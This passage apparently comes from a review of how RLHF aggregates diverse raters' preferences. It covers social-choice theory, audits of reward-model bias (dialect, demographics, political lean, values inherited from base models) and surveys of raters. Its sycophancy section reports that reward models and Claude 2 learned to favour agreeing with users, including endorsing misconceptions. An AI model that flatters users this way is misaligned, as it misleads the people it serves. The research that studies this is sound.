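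An exact method needs every type of rater to judge every pair, and it learns only from pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds of a unanimous vote for X rather than Y are the product of the individual odds, or *e* raised to the sum of the individual gaps. With one rater from the 20% minority and four from the majority, the gaps sum to 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3. When all five agree, they therefore choose X about 20 times as often as Y, so the data now reflect the strength of the minority's preference. However, all five agree only about 2% of the time, and the method discards everything else. For more than three types of rater, Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the discarded labels and still guarantee finding the right policy.

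They tested the method by relabelling Anthropic's preference data with three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on pooled labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the true average would, and one trained on unanimous labels ordered 93.9% correctly, a modest gain. They got the unanimous labels by resampling the simulated raters until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

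All of these methods estimate how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they choose. A careful rater with mild preferences can look the same as a careless rater with strong ones, so the estimated average is reliable only to the extent that everyone's choices follow the same rule.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from missing information by *distortion*, the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. They report the worst case over all possible populations. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by their own Bradley-Terry rule.

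Suppose a rater would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, even with unlimited raters. In the worst case, people get about 43% of the average utility they could have had. The proof uses a population much like the one above, in which a small minority cares strongly about one answer and the majority slightly prefers the rest.

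RLHF does worse, with a distortion in this example that can exceed 2.34 but not about 5.5 when there is no KL penalty. If the policy has to stay close to its base model, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. Gölz and colleagues show this with a case of three answers, one of which is popular and appears in nearly all the comparisons. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order. Because the base model almost never gives the popular answer, the policy can realistically choose only between the two misranked ones. If the answers in a pair are not independent draws, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

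These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical dataset. The exponential result also depends on raters comparing answers that are very different from those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the base model itself. Even so, their construction is a reason for developers to collect new comparisons on answers the policy is likely to give, whoever the raters are.

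### What one group's participation does to another

Adding raters to a pool changes the model for everyone. In the example with answers A, B and C, a model trained only on the 60% group gives A. If the 40% group joins the pool, the model gives B, so the majority gets its second choice instead of its first, and the minority gets its first choice instead of its last. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) call such effects participation externalities in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The externality of rater *n* on rater *m* is *m*'s welfare under a model trained on everyone, minus *m*'s welfare under a model trained on everyone except *n*.

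To calculate it, they assume that every rater's utility is linear in a fixed set of features:

$$u_n(y\mid x)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}\theta_n.$$

Here φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and answer, the same for every rater, and θₙ is the list of weights that rater *n* gives those features. Raters can disagree about how much each feature matters, but anything missing from φ has no effect on the score.

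Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this model to 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices between language-model answers, using 15 features derived from the text. Some raters ended up worse off than they would have been with randomly picked answers, both under standard training and under the model that maximised average welfare, so better averaging does not protect everyone. The researchers also averaged the participation effects by demographic group, but the underlying estimates are noisy. When they split each rater's comparisons into two random halves and estimated the person-to-person effects from each, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

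They estimate a welfare loss of 26.0% on this dataset, relative to the model with the highest average welfare. This figure is for a procedure that answers each question by picking a rater at random and following that person's choice. Under the linear model, standard pooled training has the same effect if raters make no errors, each rater has the same weight on every question, and the training questions match those that users ask. Part of the loss comes from the random choice, since the best model always gives the answer with the higher average utility. A strongly optimized policy would behave less randomly, so its loss could be quite different.

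In the same analysis, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if each comparison came with the rater's identity, some set of weights on individual raters, chosen separately for each question, would make standard training recover the average preference. In the example with X and Y, each comparison from the minority would have to count about three times for the reward model to learn the true gap of 0.6. On a question where the same minority had only mild preferences, a weight of three would be far too high. Matching the raters to a census gives each group one fixed weight based on its size, regardless of how much its members care about a particular question.

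### Replies to the problem

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which estimate a range of scores for each answer, for instance a mean and a variance. These models train on ordinary pooled comparisons, and the estimated range widens when raters' choices conflict. The researchers trained models on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

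The hidden context in that test was the instruction to the rater, and caution was the right response. The Pell Grant answer also has a wide range of scores, but the cause is disagreement about its value, so caution would be wrong there. A distributional model can flag an answer as contested, but pooled data contain no record of who is on each side or why. The developer also has to assume the shape of the score distribution, because comparisons alone do not determine it.

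A developer who knows each rater's group can train one reward model per group and average their scores. Shirali and colleagues suggest this as a practical way to use all the labels, though it requires training and storing several models. It also requires enough comparisons from every group, and disagreement within a group remains hidden. Instead of averaging, a developer can try to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF. But adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, so the developer cannot determine from comparisons alone which group is worst off.

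Another possibility is to give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account, and proves a distortion guarantee for every group at once, including overlapping groups. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the group that fared worst averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix of answers. The policy needs to know users' groups both during training and after deployment. Personalisation is also poorly suited to factual questions, because the answer should not depend on who is asking.

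**Explicit voting rules.** Nash learning from human feedback, the method that did worse in the coffee test, replaces the implicit Borda count with a rule called maximal lotteries. This rule selects a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example with A, B and C, it always selects A, whether or not C is in the set. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the best possible guarantee, about 2.34 in their example, even when the policy must stay close to its base model.

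Nash learning works without data on who the raters are, but it needs a reliable win rate for every pair of answers. The developer therefore has to train a model that compares two answers directly, and a pooled dataset may contain few comparisons for some pairs. The method also cannot recover how strongly people care. With only two answers to choose from, it picks the one the majority prefers, so the college-admissions chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant.

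A developer can find out how much people care by asking them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks raters how much they would pay for the answer they prefer. It notes that people often struggle to put a number on an answer's quality, even on a short rating scale. Sums of money are easier to understand, but what people would pay also depends on what they can afford. In the college-admissions case, the students who most need to hear about the grant would probably offer the least.

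## Audits of published reward models, and where their biases come from

Theory predicts what a reward model will learn from raters' choices, but researchers who study published reward models usually have to work backward from the model's scores. They can download a model and score any text, but they often know little about who labelled its training data. An audit can therefore reveal a bias without revealing its cause. The cause matters for retraining because, if the bias came from the base model, new preference pairs can only overwrite it.

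### How an audit works

Auditors usually hold the content of an answer fixed, change one feature and compare the scores. For many prompts *x*, they calculate the score difference *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′), where *y* and *y*′ are the two versions of the answer. If the feature has no effect on the score, these differences should average about zero. Reward models use different scales, so auditors often divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*. If the differences are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.5 means the first version scores higher about 69% of the time.

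If the texts come with human choices, the auditor can also measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Changing the same feature in both answers should not affect accuracy, as long as people would still choose the same answer.

It is difficult to change only one feature of a text. Rewriting a paragraph as a list can make it clearer, and translating a text into a dialect can introduce mistakes. An audit also covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found two new problems. The scores depended on the order of the answers, and they favoured the styles of particular language models.

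### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) audited 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak and that has its own grammar and pronunciation. They started with RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts with chosen and rejected answers, and removed examples containing code, which left 1,843. They then translated every prompt and answer into African American Language with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

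All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points. Accuracy on the originals ranged from 70% to 89%. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new errors affected safety. For the original PIN question, one model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but it scored "1234" higher when the question was translated.

All 17 models also scored the mainstream English versions of the texts higher than the African American Language versions, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. When prompts were translated into African American Language, every model still scored mainstream English replies above replies in the user's own dialect, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. A policy tuned against these models would therefore tend to steer conversations towards mainstream English.

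Part of the penalty may be for bad translation. Speakers of African American Language who checked the spelling rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and the translated texts contain spellings such as "divusity" for "diversity". A dialect classifier gave the translated answers an average score of 0.10 for African American Language, compared with 0.06 for the original answers and 0.39 for real examples of the dialect. An auditor would also have to score mainstream texts with random misspellings to separate the effect of dialect from that of apparent typing errors.

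On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were tweets, and the researchers scored them without a prompt, so they don't closely resemble chatbot answers. Still, the results suggest that the large effects in the main test depend partly on the translations.

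It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues regard the steering as harmful, but they cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to judge, since nobody wants worse answers because of the way they write. The researchers think one cause of the drop may be that preference datasets contain little text in the dialect. The public training sets they could check scored only 0.05 to 0.08 on the classifier. If they are right, developers need preference pairs written in African American Language, which they would not get by recruiting speakers of the dialect to compare answers in standard English.

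*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each test paired the same correct answer with two versions of a reasoning problem, one in standard American English and one in the African American dialect. Eight of the ten models gave the two versions significantly different scores on average, but the direction depended on the task. Standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, and the dialect on logic and planning. The effects were small, with a *d* of at most 0.25.

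These gaps may not affect a policy, because only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt do. If a reward model gave every answer to the dialect version of a question an extra half point, the audit would show a gap, but the ideal policy would be the same. The steering result does not have this problem, because it compares two replies to one prompt.

### Demographic groups

Reward models may also agree with some groups of people more than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world scored several language-model replies to their own messages. They measured how often each of nine reward models ranked two replies in the same order as the person who scored them. For each of nine personal attributes, they then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest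 agreement. The table gives the range of these gaps across the nine models for six of the attributes.

| Attribute | Gap in agreement (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

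The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when there are many groups and some are small, even if the differences are due to chance. Religion had ten categories, including Sikhism and folk religion, while gender had three. Although the gaps were largest for religion, the statistical evidence was strongest for location in eight of the nine models. People also wrote their own prompts, so the audit did not hold content fixed. If one group asked more questions that got replies of nearly equal quality, its choices would be harder for any reward model to predict.

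In a second test, the researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer the same controversial questions as a member of each group, then compared the average rewards. Answers from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christian, −7.08 for Muslim and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. However, these scores depend on how well the language models can imitate members of each group, and the answers may also have differed in length or quality.

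Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect where labellers live and who has access to chatbots, but they did not test this. One comparison suggests that the preference data contributes to the gaps. Two of the reward models started from versions of the same base model, Mistral 7B, but were trained on different preference data, and their gaps by location were 8.1 and 5.1 points.

The researchers also tried a repair that needs no new feedback. They trained a reward model further to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters. Without the penalty, a model could meet the goal by giving every answer the same score. In a Llama-based model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, partly because the model agreed slightly less with groups that the original had matched well. Its score also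 fell from 84.9 to 73.9 on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons, and from 94.5 to 86.1 on reasoning.

### From the scores back to the labels

Where the preference data are public, researchers can look for a tilt in the labels themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful and how assertive they were, and fitted the model

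$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The weight αᵢ estimates how much feature *i* helps an answer win when the other features are equal.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a shift from 50% to 56% would multiply the odds by about 11. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

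The regression does not separate true beliefs from false ones, so some of the reward for agreement may be deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, does separate them. Its automated grader placed answers on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and labelled the validity of each claim the user made. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

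| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual claims. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement with valid claims and generalize to invalid ones. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from competing models, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values, showed little preference for agreement overall. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of more diverse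 raters.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had itself been trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pair without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were rating answers to someone else's prompts.

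The researchers then applied best-of-N, with 4,096 draws per misconception, to a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the selection always favoured a truthful answer if there was one. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input reduced sycophancy without retraining. The reward model could apparently distinguish the better answers to some extent, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect this.

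Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

Comparing a reward model before and after training on a set of preference pairs gives more direct evidence of what it learns from them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined two versions of a small public reward model. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain 160,800 pairs. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the texts for 19 features, then regressed each version's scores on those labels, with a separate constant for each prompt. They call a feature's coefficient its *feature imprint*, the number of points the feature adds to the score, all else being equal.

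Before training on the Anthropic data, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than comparable harmful text. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The effect of eloquence on the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Scores from the later version ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. New preference pairs can therefore reverse an unwanted bias on a feature they were meant to teach, and in this case they also reduced the surface bias toward eloquence without removing it.

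Revel and colleagues use the term *alignment resistance* for the share of training pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher after training. This share was 26%, made up of 18% on which the model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, and 8% on which it agreed before training but disagreed after.

Many of these disagreements may not be errors by the reward model. GPT-4 detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Many of those labels may be mistakes, or GPT-4 and the reward model may make the same errors.

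The accuracy figures also suggest that the human choices are noisy. The regression with 23 features predicted 71.3% of them, the reward model with 52 billion parameters about 72%, and this much smaller one 74%, even on pairs from its own training data. If models this different reach about the same limit, much of the remaining error probably comes from inconsistency among raters. A developer who gave extra weight to the resistant pairs could therefore magnify raters' mistakes.

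### Bias from the base model

Christian and colleagues varied the base model while holding the preference data fixed, which none of these audits does. They did so after noticing the split between "Love" and "Freedom" in two published reward models.

In their method, exhaustive token search, the researchers give a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete reply. This produces a ranking of all the tokens rather than a sample of answers. In an earlier study of ten published reward models, they found that the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens.

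To connect these rankings with values, they used word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". *Communion* words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They scored words from these lists with ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

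On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43. The difference is also relative, since even the Llama-based models' top ten answers included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The top ten from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

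Results were less clear for a second set of lists, which covered moral concepts such as care, fairness and authority. The families again differed, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity the difference went in the same direction for both the best and the worst things. Those results may partly reflect a tendency to score particular words highly.

**Tracing the difference to pretraining.** If the reward models inherited this tilt, the language models they started from should already have it. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning.

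They also used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. Since tuning multiplies a base model's probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β), any two language models π₁ and π₂ define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The raw ratio overweights tokens that neither model would ever produce. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a million under π₂ and one in a trillion under π₁ has a log ratio of 13.8, while a word that rises from 5% to 50% has a log ratio of only 2.3. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The meaningless token then scores about 0.000007 and the word about 0.63.

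By this measure, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished Llama from Gemma, while "Love" ranked below everything except a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. The data was either about 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They scored the full vocabulary again every 1,000 training steps.

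In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps or so, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap then levelled off, although training continued to step 9,578. Across the finished models, the source of the data had little effect on the gap, but more data narrowed it, with most of the narrowing complete by about 100,000 pairs.

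That number does not hold for every base model. A reward model that started from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the others did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. The researchers also tested published Gemma- and Llama-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. A large gap remained, but that team had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. That term may also preserve the base model's biases, so the comparison doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few under ordinary training. Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and training the whole network might overwrite more of the base model.

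The gap's persistence makes sense because, under this loss, a preference pair moves the scores of the answers it contains and of similar answers. Few pairs in a general collection are likely to be about whether freedom matters more than love, so training does little to change what the reward model inherited. Far fewer than 100,000 pairs might be enough if they were written to correct the bias, but the experiments did not include any such pairs. To write them, a developer would need to know about the bias and decide what the right answer should be.

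A base model's bias can also affect the policy twice, once directly and once through a reward model that inherits it. Suppose the base model produces "Freedom" three times as often as "Love", and the reward model inherits a gap of 0.2 in favor of "Freedom". With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by 7.4, from 3:1 to about 22:1. Removing the gap from the reward model would still leave the policy's odds at 3:1.

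**How far one-word answers generalise.** People rarely use chatbots for one-word answers like the ones in these tests. The researchers' earlier study searched for high-scoring replies of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns. But Elle, who also worked on the study of inherited values, found a case where single tokens were misleading. Scored alone, tokens that occur only in dialect texts got higher rewards than tokens that occur only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, whether dialect or standard English scored higher depended on the task. One-word tests are therefore better evidence that base models influence the reward models built on them than of how a reward model will score a paragraph. The evidence also comes from only three model families, and mostly from one pair of values.

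*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supports the broader conclusion with a different method, applied to language models themselves. The researchers used a model of polite speech from cognitive science, which estimates how a speaker weighs competing goals when choosing what to say. They tracked these weights while open models went through reinforcement learning. The weights shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the alignment method.

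### Political lean from truthfulness data

A reward model can become biased on a subject that its training data barely mention. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. Three published reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

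Because those models had learned from subjective preferences, the researchers trained new ones to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets (scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts) and three sizes of the Pythia language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model also scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the lean usually increased with model size.

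Political content in the training data does not explain this. The researchers found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning statements share phrasing, using a simple model based only on short sequences of words. That model reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, but its results on the other three datasets were not clearly related to those of the full reward models.

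The models trained on truthfulness showed no significant extra lean on climate change, leaned furthest left on labour unions, and scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and taxation. These results do not fit well with another possible explanation, that some of the lean is correct because left-leaning statements are more often true on topics such as climate change.

Fulay and colleagues leave open what caused the reward models' political lean. Christian and colleagues see pretraining as the likely source, and a base model could well have learned associations between political positions and factual-sounding text. The reward models probably did not just copy the base models' opinions, though, because earlier work that Fulay and colleagues cite found that base models tend to lean further right than the same models after tuning. Researchers could test the pretraining explanation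 by training reward models from several base models on the same truthfulness data. If the lean changed with the base model, balancing the preference pairs politically would treat a bias that the pairs did not cause.

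## Surveys of raters: who they are, how they differ and how stable their answers are

Surveys can show how much raters differ from the public, and repeating questions can show whether raters answer consistently. Both matter for retraining, because a developer who recruits a more representative pool of raters assumes that they have stable preferences.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, not for their resemblance to the public. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the company compared applicants' rankings with its researchers' own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Labellers then followed the researchers' written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI stated its aim openly: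 "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic chose Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement.

Volunteers produced OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations in 35 languages with human rankings of the replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that 89.1% of the contributors they surveyed identified as male and that the median age was 26. The survey drew 270 responses from a project with more than 13,500 volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues advertised it on the project's Discord channel and expected active contributors to be more likely to respond. A small number of heavy users also supplied much of the data, so the respondents may be more representative of the people who produced most of the labels than of the volunteers as a whole. A developer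 rebalancing this dataset would have to consider both how many people from each group took part and how much each person contributed.

Less is public about the people who rate answers for current commercial models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite reports that large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, often in concentrated, low-paid teams, and that some platforms use tens of thousands of workers. Public sources rarely describe how vendors assign tasks, what raters have already seen, or whether the same people also label harmful content. Even released datasets don't always identify raters, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether 1,000 labels came from 1,000 people or from ten. Some data has no human raters. For example, GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tülu 3.

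### PRISM: different raters, different winners

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record who gave each rating. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person first answered a survey about their background, values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

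Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would influence the ratings less.

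The UK and US samples, each with at least 300 people, matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained, which the researchers partly corrected. For other countries, they set quotas so that places with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Even so, 969 of the 1,500 participants were White, only 31 were Muslim, and all of them spoke English. Matching the census on three traits also can't correct for others, such as willingness to do online studies for money.

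The ranking of the models varied with where raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because only 60 participants were from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

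How well a model did also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People from different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects, so a developer who recruits new raters and lets them write their own prompts changes the mix of subjects as well as the mix of raters. But preferences differed even when the prompt was the same, as in one cluster where seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists.

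Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample and picked the model each group rated highest on average. They also drew groups of 100 that included only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They then measured how well each choice suited the whole sample and people outside the group that made it.

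Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, even though the researchers drew them from the same representative sample, because chance has more effect on a small group's vote. If 55% of a population prefers model A to model B, a majority vote among ten randomly chosen people, with a coin toss to break ties, picks B about 38% of the time. With 100 people, that falls to about 16%.

The makeup of the rater group also mattered. In the US simulation, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose models that suited the whole sample slightly better than the representative groups' choices did, but left non-white people worse off. The average may have been higher because white people made up most of the sample, so their shared tastes counted most. A developer who judges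 a rater pool only by average satisfaction could therefore conclude that representation is unnecessary.

No model satisfied a majority. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared with three others, people rated it highest at most 45% of the time (25% would be expected if all four were equally good). The simulation only covered the choice between finished models, so it doesn't show how much a reward model would change if it were trained on feedback from different people. Other researchers have since run a rating study in the US and Germany and a survey in five countries.

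### Ratings without a settled preference

Participants in a rating study have to move the slider somewhere even if they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect settled preferences, using two ideas from the behavioural sciences. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording can produce a different answer.

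Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs (20%) in their main count, but 24,138 among 43,933 pairs (55%) in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how common the problem is. In about half of the 136 cases, the two answers were not identical, so the difference in score may have been justified.

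In 44 cases, scores for the same answer to the same prompt from the same model differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of these cases to be non-attitudes, all involving small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 involved value-laden subjects, so this test provides little evidence about the contested judgements that matter most to their argument. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many identical repeats people scored consistently.

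Some of these people may not have changed their minds over time. After the first turn, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model, which can be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to someone giving thanks for investment advice, and the same person is unlikely to have received that reply word for word in two separate conversations. Someone who sees two identical answers may score them differently only because they think the scores are supposed to differ. The label would still not reflect a preference, but the task design would be the cause, so recruiting different raters would not help.

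A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a 100-point scale. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. This is better evidence about value judgements, but it covers only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

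**Removing inconsistent raters.** To see how inconsistency affects combined judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave much more similar scores to prompts on the same theme than to prompts in general. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts.

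That figure doesn't necessarily measure how many labels were wrong. The researchers simulated majority votes among five raters and compared the results with votes drawn from the full pool. Labels flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Since both halves produced flips, some flips probably come from changing who votes, regardless of how consistent those raters are. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

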